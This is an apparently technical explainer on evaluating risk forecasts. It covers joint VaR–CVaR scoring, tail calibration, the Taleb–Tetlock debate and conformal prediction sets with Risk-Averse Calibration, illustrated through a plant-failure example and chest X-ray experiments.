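For any C, the expected score is smallest when R is smallest. This happens when V is the true VaR, and R is then the true CVaR. With R fixed, the slope of the expected score in C is e^(−C) × (C − R), which is negative when C is below R and positive when C is above R. The best C is therefore the true CVaR.

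The score also resolves the problem with the two kinds of day. If we measure losses in units of ten, the forecaster who announces the exact pairs has an average score of −0.073, while the one who announces (15, 20.25) every day scores 0.071. Lower scores are better, so the exact forecaster wins, but would have lost if we had judged the two only on the calibration of their CVaRs.

*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) concludes that the argument against CVaR based on elicitability has "fallen by the wayside". That argument still applies to a bank that reports CVaR alone. But a bank that can calculate its CVaR can also calculate its VaR, so reporting both should take little extra work.

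Fissler and colleagues suggest using the joint score to compare a bank's model with a standard method chosen by the regulator. The regulator could accept the model unless it is significantly worse than the standard method, or only if it is significantly better. The second rule puts the burden of proof on the bank, much as drug regulators ask companies to show that a new medicine works.

In a simulation to test the idea, returns were normally distributed with a mean that changed from day to day. One model used each day's mean, while the other used only the long-run distribution of returns. Both were calibrated, but the first was more informative. Each of the 10,000 simulated tests covered 250 days. When the bank used the more informative model, it landed in the green zone 94% of the time in a traditional test of expected shortfall and 87% of the time in a comparative test, where green means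 significantly better than the standard method.

When the bank's model was worse than the regulator's method, the traditional tests still tended to accept it. They check only whether forecasts are right given the information behind them, so a bank can pass while ignoring useful information.

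## Why do small calibration errors matter more for rare, costly outcomes?

Supervisors can check a bank's 99% value at risk (VaR) within a year because daily losses should exceed an accurate estimate two or three times in that period. Failures that happen once in a thousand days provide far less evidence for checking a forecast. If they are also very costly, a tiny error in their forecast probability can lead to the wrong decision.

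### An error of 0.2 percentage points

Suppose a plant failure costs 1,000,000 and halting for the day costs 2,000. The forecaster puts the chance of failure at 0.1%, but on days with that forecast the plant fails 0.3% of the time. A risk-neutral operator halts when the chance of failure exceeds 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%, so the operator proceeds even though halting would have a lower expected loss.

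| Risk of proceeding | Calculated from the forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| CVaR at 1% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| VaR at 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the forecast were 30% and the true probability 30.2%, the expected loss would be wrong by the same 2,000, but the operator would be right to halt either way. The more a failure costs compared with halting, the closer the threshold for halting is to zero, where an error of 0.2 points can mean that the true risk is three times the forecast.

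An operator who minimises CVaR halts here under either figure, because both are far above the 2,000 cost of halting. But if halting cost 200,000, this operator would wrongly proceed. An operator who set aside a reserve equal to the forecast's CVaR would have a third of the right amount.

### Where the factor of 1/α comes from

Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula shows why an α of 1% makes the error in CVaR 100 times the error in expected loss. As in the earlier bound for expected loss, R is the range of possible losses and d is the gap between the forecast and true probabilities. With more than two outcomes, d is half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities.

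1. Choose any reserve t between the smallest and largest loss. The loss beyond the reserve, max(L − t, 0), varies by at most R, so its expected value under the forecast is within R × d of its true expected value.
2. The formula divides this expected value by α and adds t. The two totals therefore differ by at most R × d/α.
3. CVaR is the smallest total over all t. If two curves are never more than a certain distance apart, their lowest points are no further apart than that.

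The result is

error in CVaR ≤ (1/α) × R × d,

whereas the error in expected loss is at most R × d. The earlier bound on the extra expected loss from trusting a forecast gains the same factor for someone who minimises each day's CVaR. To know the CVaR at 1% to within 2,000, the plant operator needs a probability that is right to within 0.002 percentage points.

For a yes/no event, the factor is exact as long as both probabilities are at most α. The error does not keep growing as α shrinks. At α = 0.3%, the forecast implies a CVaR of 333,333 and the true CVaR is 1,000,000. At α = 0.1%, both are 1,000,000, because the worst 0.1% of days are all failures under either probability.

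*A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) proves a version that also holds when losses have no upper limit. It replaces R × d with the average distance losses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. At the plant, 0.2% of cases would have to move by 1,000,000, which is an average of 2,000 across all cases. Dividing by 1% again gives 200,000.

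With heavy-tailed losses, misjudging even a tiny share of cases can matter a great deal. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) bounds the error in CVaR for two distributions that match to within ε except in a share ε of cases. The bound has the same factor of 1/α, but when little is known about the losses beyond their finite variance, it shrinks only like √ε. Making the forecast 100 times as accurate then improves the bound only about tenfold.

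### How many trials it takes to check a small probability

Suppose a plant runs n times without failing. If the chance of failure is p each time and the runs are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

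| To show that the chance of failure is below | Runs without a failure | Time at one run a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the risk-neutral threshold) | 1,500 | 4 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 82 years |
| 0.002% (the threshold for CVaR at 1%) | 150,000 | 411 years |

These requirements assume that no failures occur. A plant with a true daily failure chance of 0.1% has only a 22% chance of running for 1,500 days without a failure, so it would usually not pass the test for the 0.2% threshold even though it is safe enough.

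A year without failures is only weak evidence that a forecast of 0.1% per day is right. The plant has a 69% chance of such a year if the forecast is right, and a 33% chance if the true daily probability is 0.3%. Over 3,000 days, the operator would expect three failures in the first case and nine in the second. An operator who rejects the forecast after six or more failures would reject a correct forecast about 8% of the time and miss the threefold error about 12% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the plant stays the same for eight years, so an operator who replaces the main pump may have to start counting again.

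### Why average scores hide the error

Expected calibration error does not measure the consequences of a wrong forecast. A forecaster who always says 0.1% when the true probability is 0.3% has an error of 0.002, while one who always says 30% when the true probability is 35% has an error of 0.05, 25 times as large. Yet the plant operator loses an extra 1,000 a day by trusting the first forecaster and nothing by trusting the second.

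The Brier score has a similar weakness. If the true probability is 0.3%, a forecast of 0.3% has an expected score of 0.002991 and a forecast of 0.1% has 0.002995 (lower is better). The wrong forecast also scores better on the 99.7% of days without a failure. The expected gap between the two average scores takes about 12,000 days to reach twice its standard error. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasts that call an event nearly impossible when it then happens, but it still needs about 8,600 days. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

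More data would eventually show whether a probability is 0.1% or 0.3%. But Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that some errors in the tail of a forecast can have an arbitrarily small effect on its expected score. This holds for every proper score (one whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution), as long as the expected scores are finite.

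Let S(q, r) be the expected score of forecast q when outcomes follow r. Let h be a distribution with a heavier tail than r, and let m be the mixture λh + (1 − λ)r, where λ is small.

1. Expected scores are averages over outcomes, so S(m, m) = (1 − λ) × S(m, r) + λ × S(m, h).
2. Because the score is proper, S(m, m) is at most S(r, m), and S(m, h) is at least S(h, h).
3. Splitting S(r, m) in the same way as in step 1 and rearranging gives

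S(m, r) − S(r, r) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × ( S(r, h) − S(h, h) ).

As λ shrinks, the penalty for forecasting m instead of r disappears. But m has the heavier tail however small λ is.

Suppose the forecaster correctly gives a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000 but overlooks a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. The overlooked risk doubles the expected loss, from 1,000 to about 2,000. But omitting it changes the expected Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, by only about two trillionths.

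Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of well-behaved companion forecasts makes certain tail properties elicitable. These properties include the largest possible loss and how quickly the chance of ever larger losses falls. A mixture of two distributions has the larger of their two maximum losses, whatever the weights. CVaR is less extreme, since it needs only VaR as a companion. The theorem therefore does not rule out scoring CVaR forecasts, though a score may still need an impractical amount of data.

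### Tail calibration

If scores are poor at judging tails, one can check the calibration of the tail directly. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split this into two checks above a high threshold t. The first concerns how often outcomes exceed t:

occurrence ratio = (the share of outcomes above t) / (the average forecast probability of exceeding t).

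The ratio should be close to 1. At the plant it is 0.3%/0.1% = 3, so failures are three times as frequent as forecast.

The other check concerns severity. For each outcome y above t, one calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

where F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most y. This is the position of y within the part of the forecast that lies beyond t. If the forecast describes severity correctly, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that extreme outcomes are worse than forecast. A forecast is tail-calibrated if it passes both checks in the limit as t rises towards the largest possible outcome.

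A forecaster can pass either the occurrence check or the severity check and fail the other. A forecaster who halves the correct probability of every outcome beyond some threshold still describes severity correctly, but those outcomes happen twice as often as forecast, which gives an occurrence ratio of 2. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the danger level varies from day to day, and the forecaster uses a level drawn independently from the same distribution. The forecaster predicts the right number of extreme outcomes overall, but they happen mostly on dangerous days, which the forecaster cannot identify, so they are nearly always worse than forecast.

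A fully calibrated forecast is also calibrated in the tails, but a forecast can pass the popular percentile check without being calibrated there. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster randomly predicts an even spread either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The errors cancel, so the forecaster passes the percentile check. But the forecaster gives outcomes above 0.9 an average probability of 30%, when they occur only 10% of the time.

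Allen and colleagues tested the idea on one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, covering 81,548 cases. They compared the 51 simulations of a leading weather model, a smoothed version of these, and two statistical corrections, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, which roughly 3%, 1% and 0.5% of past observations exceeded.

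Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall, but the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated in the tail because they gave heavy rain too low a probability. The extreme value forecasts were much better there, although they still failed some significance tests, such as the severity test at 5 mm. Yet the logistic forecasts did about 1% better on a standard score for whole distributions, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the correction that was worse in the tail.

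About 400 of the cases would lie above the highest threshold if the past percentiles still held. An event with a one in 10,000 chance would have happened about eight times in the same data. The meteorologists could pool data from 112 stations, but an operator with a single plant can't do that. Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, does not show that a forecaster can tell dangerous days from safe ones. Testing for that ability means repeating the checks separately for different conditions, which leaves even fewer extreme cases in each group.

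### The dispute over yes/no forecasts

Most forecasting tournaments ask yes/no questions, and researchers disagree about whether we can learn much about real losses from a good record on them. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting tournaments, discussed this in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They contrast "binaries", which have a yes/no payoff, with exposures whose size varies, such as the damage from a war. They have since disagreed about what follows from the difference.

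Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that a yes/no forecast leaves out the size of the loss. For losses that are never negative, the contribution to expected loss from all losses above a threshold K is

K × P(L > K) + the integral from K upwards of P(L > x).

Multiplying the forecast probability that a loss will exceed a threshold by the loss at that threshold understates the expected loss from such events, because it leaves out the amount by which losses exceed the threshold. When losses follow a normal distribution, the omitted part is fairly small. At the threshold exceeded 1% of the time, the expected loss from these events is 1.14 times the simple product. With fat tails, P(L > x) falls only as a power of x, x^(−k), where a smaller tail index k means a fatter tail. If k is above 1, the ratio approaches k/(k − 1) as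 the threshold rises. For k = 1.16, which corresponds to the familiar rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the ratio is more than seven.

The table applies this to the plant. In the last two rows, a failure costs at least 1,000,000 and can cost any amount more:

| Cost of a failure | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 0.3% | CVaR at 1%, at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
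| Tail index 2 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Tail index 1.16 | 7,250 | 21,750 | 2,175,000 |

With a tail index of 1.16, the operator should halt even if the 0.1% forecast is exactly right. Ignoring severity makes the estimate of expected loss about seven times too low, which is a bigger error than the threefold error in the probability.

Past losses may not reveal the missing term either. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate that with a tail index of about 1.13, it takes 10^14 observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. If the index is 1 or less, as they estimate for pandemics, the mean is infinite and the sample average never converges. The average Brier score converges quickly in either case because each day's score lies between 0 and 1, so a forecaster can have a stable, excellent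 record while the losses remain unpredictable. The paper calls it a "masquerade" to assess tail risk with forecasting tournaments.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this was never the purpose of their tournaments. The US intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock's programme had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and comparison groups on more than 400 such questions over four years.

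They also argue that people who worry about catastrophes need good forecasters. Anyone who raises an alarm must balance missed disasters against false alarms, and a better forecaster catches the same share of disasters with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results. The table applies their false-alarm rates to a plant that would fail on 0.3% of days, with an operator who halts at each alarm:

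| Failures caught | False alarms, best forecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters | Daily loss, best | Daily loss, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 1,822 | 2,121 |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 1,482 | 1,821 |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 1,831 | 1,950 |

Always halting loses the operator 2,000 a day. At the best of these settings, the better forecasters reduce that loss by 518 a day, and the ordinary ones by 179. If a failure always costs 1,000,000, Taleb's missing term is zero and these savings are real.

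But the calculation assumes that skill at forecasting events with a 10% to 90% chance carries over to events with a 0.3% chance. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this and that they expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. A tournament of the same size could not settle this. With 400 independent questions about events like the plant failure, there is a 67% chance that none happens if each event has a 0.1% probability, and a 30% chance if each has a 0.3% probability.

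In their rejoinder *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask for evidence that better probabilities help decision makers at all. They doubt that raising the estimated chance of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. The same change would make no difference at the plant, since both figures are far above the threshold. But a change from 0.1% to 0.3% saves the risk-neutral operator 1,000 a day.

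A small error in a probability can produce a large error in the corresponding loss. Suppose an operator believes that losses exceed some level on 0.1% of days, but they actually do so on 0.3%. With a tail index of 1.16, the level that losses actually exceed on 0.1% of days is about 2.6 times as high as the operator thinks. With an index of 0.5, it is nine times as high.

Taleb's objection applies to forecasts of whether a loss will exceed a threshold. A fully calibrated forecast of the size of the loss would also give the right chance of every larger loss, so a risk-neutral operator could still act on it whenever the expected losses are finite. Such a forecast is hard to check, because the largest losses may be missing from the record.

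Decision makers still need a probability when losses have fat tails. Tetlock and colleagues point out that without one, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe could veto any technology. With a tail index of 1.16, the plant operator should proceed if the chance of failure is below about 0.028%, down from 0.2%. Showing that the plant meets this threshold would take nearly 11,000 days (about 30 years) without a failure, and the operator would also have to know the tail index.

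## What do prediction sets offer someone who wants a limit on losses?

Someone who cannot tell how bad a rare failure will be may settle for a limit on losses that holds in most cases. For example, a hospital might state how badly each patient's treatment could turn out, and want that limit to hold for 95% of patients. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani and colleagues prove that well-chosen prediction sets are all such a decision maker needs. But the 95% is an average over all patients, and the plan that gives the best limits under that requirement can be reckless in the most dangerous cases.

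### A stated limit for each case

In each case, the decision maker sees some information x, chooses an action a(x) and states a limit t(x) on the loss. The limits must hold in at least a share 1 − α of all cases:

P( L(a(X), Y) ≤ t(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

A case in which the loss exceeds the stated limit is a miss. Among the policies with few enough misses, the best is the one with the lowest average limit. (Kiyani and colleagues use utilities, so their limit is a floor, which they call a utility certificate.)

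If the condition had to hold for every x separately, the lowest loss limit an action could meet would be its VaR given x. The decision maker would then pick the action with the smallest VaR in each case, like the plant operator who applies VaR to each forecast. Kiyani and colleagues start with this aim but relax it, because it depends on the true probabilities in each case, which cannot be determined from a finite amount of data. They require only a marginal guarantee, so misses can be more frequent in some kinds of case if they are less frequent in others.

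### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from 1999, turns any forecaster's output into prediction sets that contain the true outcome with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α. In the most common version, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, the user sets aside some past cases and scores each by how badly the outcome fitted the forecast. The score might be 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave that outcome. With 99 past cases and α = 5%, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score, and the prediction set for a new case contains every outcome that would score no more than the cutoff. The method assumes that the 99 past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The score of the new case's true outcome is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so the set contains that outcome with probability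 at least 95%.

The forecaster doesn't have to be calibrated or even good. Poor forecasts just make the sets larger. The method needs at least 19 past cases for α = 5% and 999 for α = 0.1%, because with fewer the set has to include every outcome.

Hullman and colleagues warn that some applied researchers wrongly describe prediction sets as giving a guarantee for each individual. Suppose the plant operator's forecasts are again 2% on 80% of days and 20% on the rest. A prediction set containing only "works" would be right on 94.4% of all days, but only 80% of the days with a 20% forecast.

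### Why prediction sets are enough

Under the worst-case rule, a decision maker chooses the action whose largest loss over the prediction set is smallest, and takes that largest loss as the limit. The actual loss stays within this limit whenever the true outcome is in the set. So if the sets contain the true outcome in at least 1 − α of cases, the limit holds in at least 1 − α of cases.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a decision maker using the best prediction sets can do as well as with any policy whose limits hold in at least 1 − α of cases, even one designed with full knowledge of the probabilities. These sets therefore lose nothing useful by not showing which of their members are likely.

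1. In each case, let C(x) be the set of outcomes y for which L(a(x), y) ≤ t(x).
2. The true outcome is in C(x) exactly when the policy keeps its limit. The sets therefore contain the true outcome in at least 1 − α of cases.
3. Over C(x), the action a(x) never loses more than t(x). The worst-case rule chooses the action with the smallest maximum loss over C(x), so the limit it states is no higher than t(x).
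4. If C(x) is empty, add the outcome that allows the smallest loss in the whole problem. The worst-case rule then states that smallest loss as its limit, which cannot be higher than t(x).

Simeone gives a similar proof for a single observation, where the limit is the VaR.

Step 1 builds the set from the action and the limit, so a supplier who can build the best set already knows which action the user should take, and could just as well announce that action and its limit.

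Other users receive sets that someone else designed, and know only how often the sets contain the true outcome. For α below 50%, Kiyani and colleagues prove that no rule has a better worst case than the worst-case rule. This is because every case might come with the least helpful set, and the outcome might always be the one in that set that is worst for the chosen action. No rule could then keep a lower limit on losses. But other rules can match the worst-case rule in the worst case. If the operator receives the set "works" on some days and "works or fails" on others, both the worst-case rule and halting every day have a limit of 5 in the worst case.

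### Dividing the misses between cases

The best sets depend on how the policy distributes the allowed probability of a miss across cases. Let T(x, m) be the lowest loss limit that any action can keep in case x with miss probability at most m, which is the smallest VaR at level m among the available actions. The decision maker must choose m for each case to minimize the average limit while keeping the average m at or below α.

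Kiyani and colleagues prove that this comes down to finding one number, β, which acts as the price of a miss. In each case, the decision maker chooses the m that minimises

T(x, m) + β × m.

They then adjust β until the average of m is α. A single β is enough for all cases because every miss counts equally toward that average. If a miss lowered the limit more in one case than in another, moving a miss from the second case to the first would lower the average limit.

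At the plant, the operator can halt with a limit of 5 and no misses, or proceed with a limit of 0 and a miss whenever the plant fails. If p is the chance of failure, proceeding is better when β × p is less than 5, so the operator proceeds on "2%" days if β is below 250 and on "20%" days if β is below 25.

| Plan | Average stated limit | Misses | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halt | 5 | 0% | 5 |
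| Proceed on "2%" days only | 1 | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| Proceed on "20%" days only | 4 | 4% | 8 |
| Always proceed | 0 | 5.6% | 5.6 |

When α is 5%, the best of these plans is to proceed on "2%" days and halt on "20%" days. Stating a separate limit for each day also removes a flaw of VaR computed over all days, which is the same for this plan and its reverse.

When α is 6%, the best plan is to proceed every day with a stated limit of 0. The guarantee holds because the plant fails on only 5.6% of days. But the plant fails on one in five of the dangerous days, and the average loss is higher than if the plant never ran. A risk-neutral operator would halt on those days, as would one who minimised VaR at 6% after each forecast, so both are more cautious than an operator who follows this supposedly risk-averse plan.

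Even an α of 5% is safe here only if the operator must do the same thing after every "20%" forecast. The theorem about β assumes that cases vary continuously, so exact ties are rare. When ties occur, Kiyani and colleagues break them by adding a little random noise to the probabilities. At the plant, this would split the "20%" days at random, and the operator would proceed on 85% of them to use up the misses that α still allows. The average limit would fall from 1 to 0.15, while the average loss would rise from 2.6 to 5.15.

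The best plan may also include limits that are certain to be exceeded. Suppose that on 1% of days the operator will lose 100 whatever they do. Only a limit of 100 or more would hold on such a day. Stating a limit of 0 guarantees a miss but lowers the limit by 100, whereas proceeding on "20%" days lowers it by only 25 per miss. With α at 5%, the best plan is therefore to state a limit of 0 on the days when the loss is certain.

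### Risk-Averse Calibration

So far, we have assumed that the decision maker knows the true probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), instead uses forecasts from any model and adjusts β using n past cases with known outcomes. It also requires a table of losses and a value of α.

1. For each case and each m, use the forecast to calculate T(x, m) and the action that achieves it.
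2. For any given β, choose the m that minimises T(x, m) + β × m. This determines an action, a limit and a prediction set, which contains the outcomes whose losses are within the limit.
3. When a new case arrives, take each possible outcome y in turn and suppose that it is the true one. Find the smallest β for which the sets contain the outcomes of at least 1 − α of all n + 1 cases.
4. Include y in the final set if the new case's set at that β contains it.
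5. Apply the worst-case rule to the final set.

Suppose the operator has records for 999 days, with 16 failures on 800 "2%" days and 40 failures on 199 "20%" days, and that today's forecast is 20%. With α at 6%, the algorithm allows 60 misses in 1,000 days. Even if the plant fails today, running it every day would produce only 57 misses, so β can stay below 25. Today's set then contains only "works", and the operator proceeds. With α at 5%, the algorithm allows only 50 misses. The 56 past failures already exceed this, so β has to rise until the sets for "20%" days contain both outcomes, and the operator halts.

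The guarantee depends on exchangeability, as in ordinary conformal prediction. When y is the true outcome, step 3 treats the new case like the past ones, so the new case is no more likely to be a miss than any past case. This holds however poor the model is, because the quality of the forecasts affects only how low the limits are.

RAC assumes that the action does not affect the outcome, as when the outcome is whether a patient has a disease. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes that depend on the action, such as recovery under different treatments. It builds a separate set for each action and again uses a single β to divide up the misses.

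### Tests on chest X-rays and film ratings

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays in four categories. They trained an image-recognition network on 70% of the images, used 10% for calibration and tested on the other 20%. ChatGPT drew up the utilities for four possible actions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Subtracting each utility from 10 gives these losses:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
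|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

They compared RAC with the best response to a decision-calibrated forecast and with the worst-case rule applied to three other kinds of conformal set. Two of these used general-purpose scores, and the third used a score designed for the worst-case rule.

Best response had the lowest average loss, but it took no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. With α at 2%, RAC reduced that share to under 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%, or at most half a point on the ten-point scale. RAC also gave lower limits on loss than the other conformal methods at every α, and its average loss was lower. All the conformal methods stayed within their permitted miss rates.

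The second test used users' film ratings from one to five stars. Recommending a film with y stars gives a loss of 3 − y, so a one-star film gives a loss of 2 and a five-star film a gain of 2. Not recommending a film gives a loss of zero. With α at 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer one- and two-star films than best response did, but its average utility was 15% lower.

These results come from the February 2025 preprint. The version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning has the same theorems and film results, and suggests that users choose α by comparing the trade-offs at different values. That choice can matter a lot. At the plant, raising α from 5% to 6% reverses the decision on dangerous days.

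Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, repeated the X-ray test while developing a version of RAC with a guarantee for each action. They report how often each method chose each action when α was 5%:

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 44% | 2% | 0% | 54% |
| RAC | 31% | 1% | 0% | 68% |
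| Conformal sets with a simple score | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

RAC's sets were larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction. At α = 2%, they contained an average of 3.65 of the four conditions, compared with 2.80 for the simple score. The loss table shows why larger sets can have lower loss limits. Once a set contains "normal" and any other condition, running more tests has the smallest worst-case loss, 6. Adding the remaining conditions doesn't raise that limit, so RAC can include them and concentrate its misses on patients for whom a smaller set lowers the limit.

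RAC's sets can also change in surprising ways. Suppose the forecast for one patient is 30% normal, 25% pneumonia, 25% COVID-19 and 20% lung opacity:

| β | Prediction set | Action | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | All four conditions | More tests | 6 |
| 7.5 to 10 | All except "normal" | More tests | 3 |
| Below 7.5 | "Normal" only | No action | 0 |

An ordinary conformal set only loses members as α rises. Here the set switches from everything except "normal" to "normal" alone, and the patient gets no care despite a 70% chance of being ill. Under best response, the doctor would order more tests, which have an expected loss of 3.05, compared with 6.8 for no action. Such a low β arises only when α is large, but it makes the method less cautious than a risk-neutral doctor, as it did at the plant.

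### What explains the untreated COVID-19 patients?

Kiyani and colleagues present the X-ray result as a danger of fully trusting a model, but the losses they used suggest other explanations. Suppose a forecast gives probability p to "normal" and the rest to COVID-19. Taking no action has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), and ordering more tests has an expected loss of 6p + 2 × (1 − p). Taking no action therefore has the lower expected loss only when p exceeds 8/14, or about 57%. The threshold varies with how the remaining probability is divided among conditions, but it is never below 54%.

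Over 60% of the patients with COVID-19 must therefore have had forecasts that put "normal" above 54%. These forecasts could still be calibrated if the patients' X-rays looked much like those of a larger number of healthy people. The forecasts would then carry too little information about COVID-19. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their experiment, best response took no action for 44% of all patients, so if the two models were similar, patients with COVID-19 were more likely than the average patient to go without care.

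The loss table also makes leaving COVID-19 untreated look like a fairly minor mistake, with a loss of 10 compared with 6 for ordering needless tests on a healthy person. If the loss for untreated COVID-19 were 56, a risk-neutral doctor choosing between no action and more tests would take no action only when the probability of "normal" exceeded 90%. RAC has the same threshold when β is 60. Part of RAC's advantage may therefore come from treating untreated COVID-19 as a critical mistake when the loss table does not.

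Much of the reduction also follows from α. With these losses, the worst-case rule takes no action only when "normal" is the only label in the set, so every ill patient who gets no care is a miss. When α is 2%, such patients can make up at most about 2% of all patients, whichever kind of conformal set the doctor uses. A doctor who ordered more tests for everyone would leave no ill patient without care, and the simple score in Zhu and colleagues' experiment came close to that. RAC improves on such methods by ordering fewer needless tests while keeping to the same miss rate.

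### Would a calibrated forecast do as well?

Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets suffice for this kind of risk aversion, but other forms of prediction can suffice too. For example, a user who has a fully calibrated distribution and knows how often each forecast occurs can calculate the limits and miss rate of any plan based on the forecasts, and so find the best β themselves.

Prediction sets are practical because their guarantee needs far less data. Checking full calibration across many outcomes takes an enormous number of cases, while conformal sets can work with a few dozen, even when the model is uncalibrated. But sets give the user less information. Hullman and colleagues point out that a risk-neutral person has no single best way to use a set, because it does not show which outcomes are likely. Such a person also has to consider outcomes outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making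 Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) stresses that these may cause much larger losses.

### Can one forecast serve many risk-averse users?

A supplier of calibrated forecasts can serve risk-neutral users without knowing their losses. Kiyani and colleagues ask in their preprint whether the same is possible for risk-averse users, but do not answer the question.

Many users can share one prediction set and each will have a valid limit on losses, because the proof that the worst-case rule keeps its limit works for any table of losses. But a set designed for one user may be useless to another. Suppose a second hospital decides only whether to isolate each patient. It loses 4 by isolating someone without COVID-19 and 10 by failing to isolate someone who has it. RAC often gives the first hospital a set with all four conditions, because the extra members don't raise that hospital's limit. Under the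 worst-case rule, the second hospital would then have to isolate the patient, even if the chance of COVID-19 was one in a thousand.

Full calibration would serve both hospitals but would require a lot of data. A weaker condition, similar to decision calibration, would be enough for users who care only about their overall miss rate. This condition requires that, among all the cases in which the forecasts lead a user to a particular action and limit, the average forecast probability of a miss equal the actual frequency of misses. The user's calculated miss rate is then correct, even if individual forecasts are wrong.

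The earlier argument for following a decision-calibrated forecast also applies here, with the average limit and the miss rate in place of the average loss. No plan that is certain to keep to its miss rate can guarantee a lower average limit than the plan that looks best according to the forecasts. But to serve users whose losses are unknown, a supplier would need forecasts that pass these checks for every possible combination of actions and limits, which could again take a lot of data.

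## What if the losses beyond that limit are catastrophic?

A limit on losses that holds in 95% of cases does not bound the loss in the other 5%. Because VaR ignores the size of those losses, an operator who minimises it can take a risk that a risk-neutral operator would refuse. Suppose a plant failure costs 1,000 instead of 100, while halting still costs 5. When the forecast probability of failure is 2%, proceeding has an expected loss of 20, but its VaR at 5% is still 0. The risk-neutral operator therefore halts, while the operator who minimises VaR proceeds.

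Simeone measures this blind spot by the gap between CVaR and VaR, which is the amount by which the average loss in the worst cases exceeds the stated limit. Here the gap is 400, up from 40 when a failure caused a loss of 100.

### A charge for outcomes outside the set

The worst-case rule also ignores losses beyond the limit, because it considers only the outcomes in the prediction set. On a day with a 2% chance of failure, a set containing only "works" is right 98% of the time, and proceeding loses nothing if the plant works. Wang and Dobriban, in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the set but judge each action by how large its expected loss could be if the decision maker knows only that the outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α.

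Let I be the action's largest loss inside the set and O its largest loss outside.

1. Suppose the outcome falls outside the set with probability m, which is at most α. The expected loss is then at most (1 − m) × I + m × O.
2. As m rises from 0 to α, this bound changes at a constant rate, so it is largest at one end. It equals I when m is 0, and (1 − α) × I + α × O when m is α.
3. Some distribution reaches each of these values. It puts all the probability inside the set on the worst outcome there, and any probability outside on the worst outcome there.

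The larger of the two values is

worst-case expected loss = I + α × max(O − I, 0).

If the set is "works" and α is 5%, this gives 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for proceeding and 5 for halting, so the operator halts. With this set, the operator would proceed only if the loss from a failure were less than 100.

The formula assumes that the chance of a miss is at most α in every kind of case, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. Suppose α is 5%, a failure costs 80, and a badly designed prediction set contains only "works" on days with a 20% chance of failure and both outcomes on days with a 2% chance. It misses on 4% of all days, which is within the permitted 5%. On days with a 20% chance of failure, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.05 × 80 = 4 for proceeding, so the operator proceeds, although the true expected loss is 0.20 × 80 = 16.

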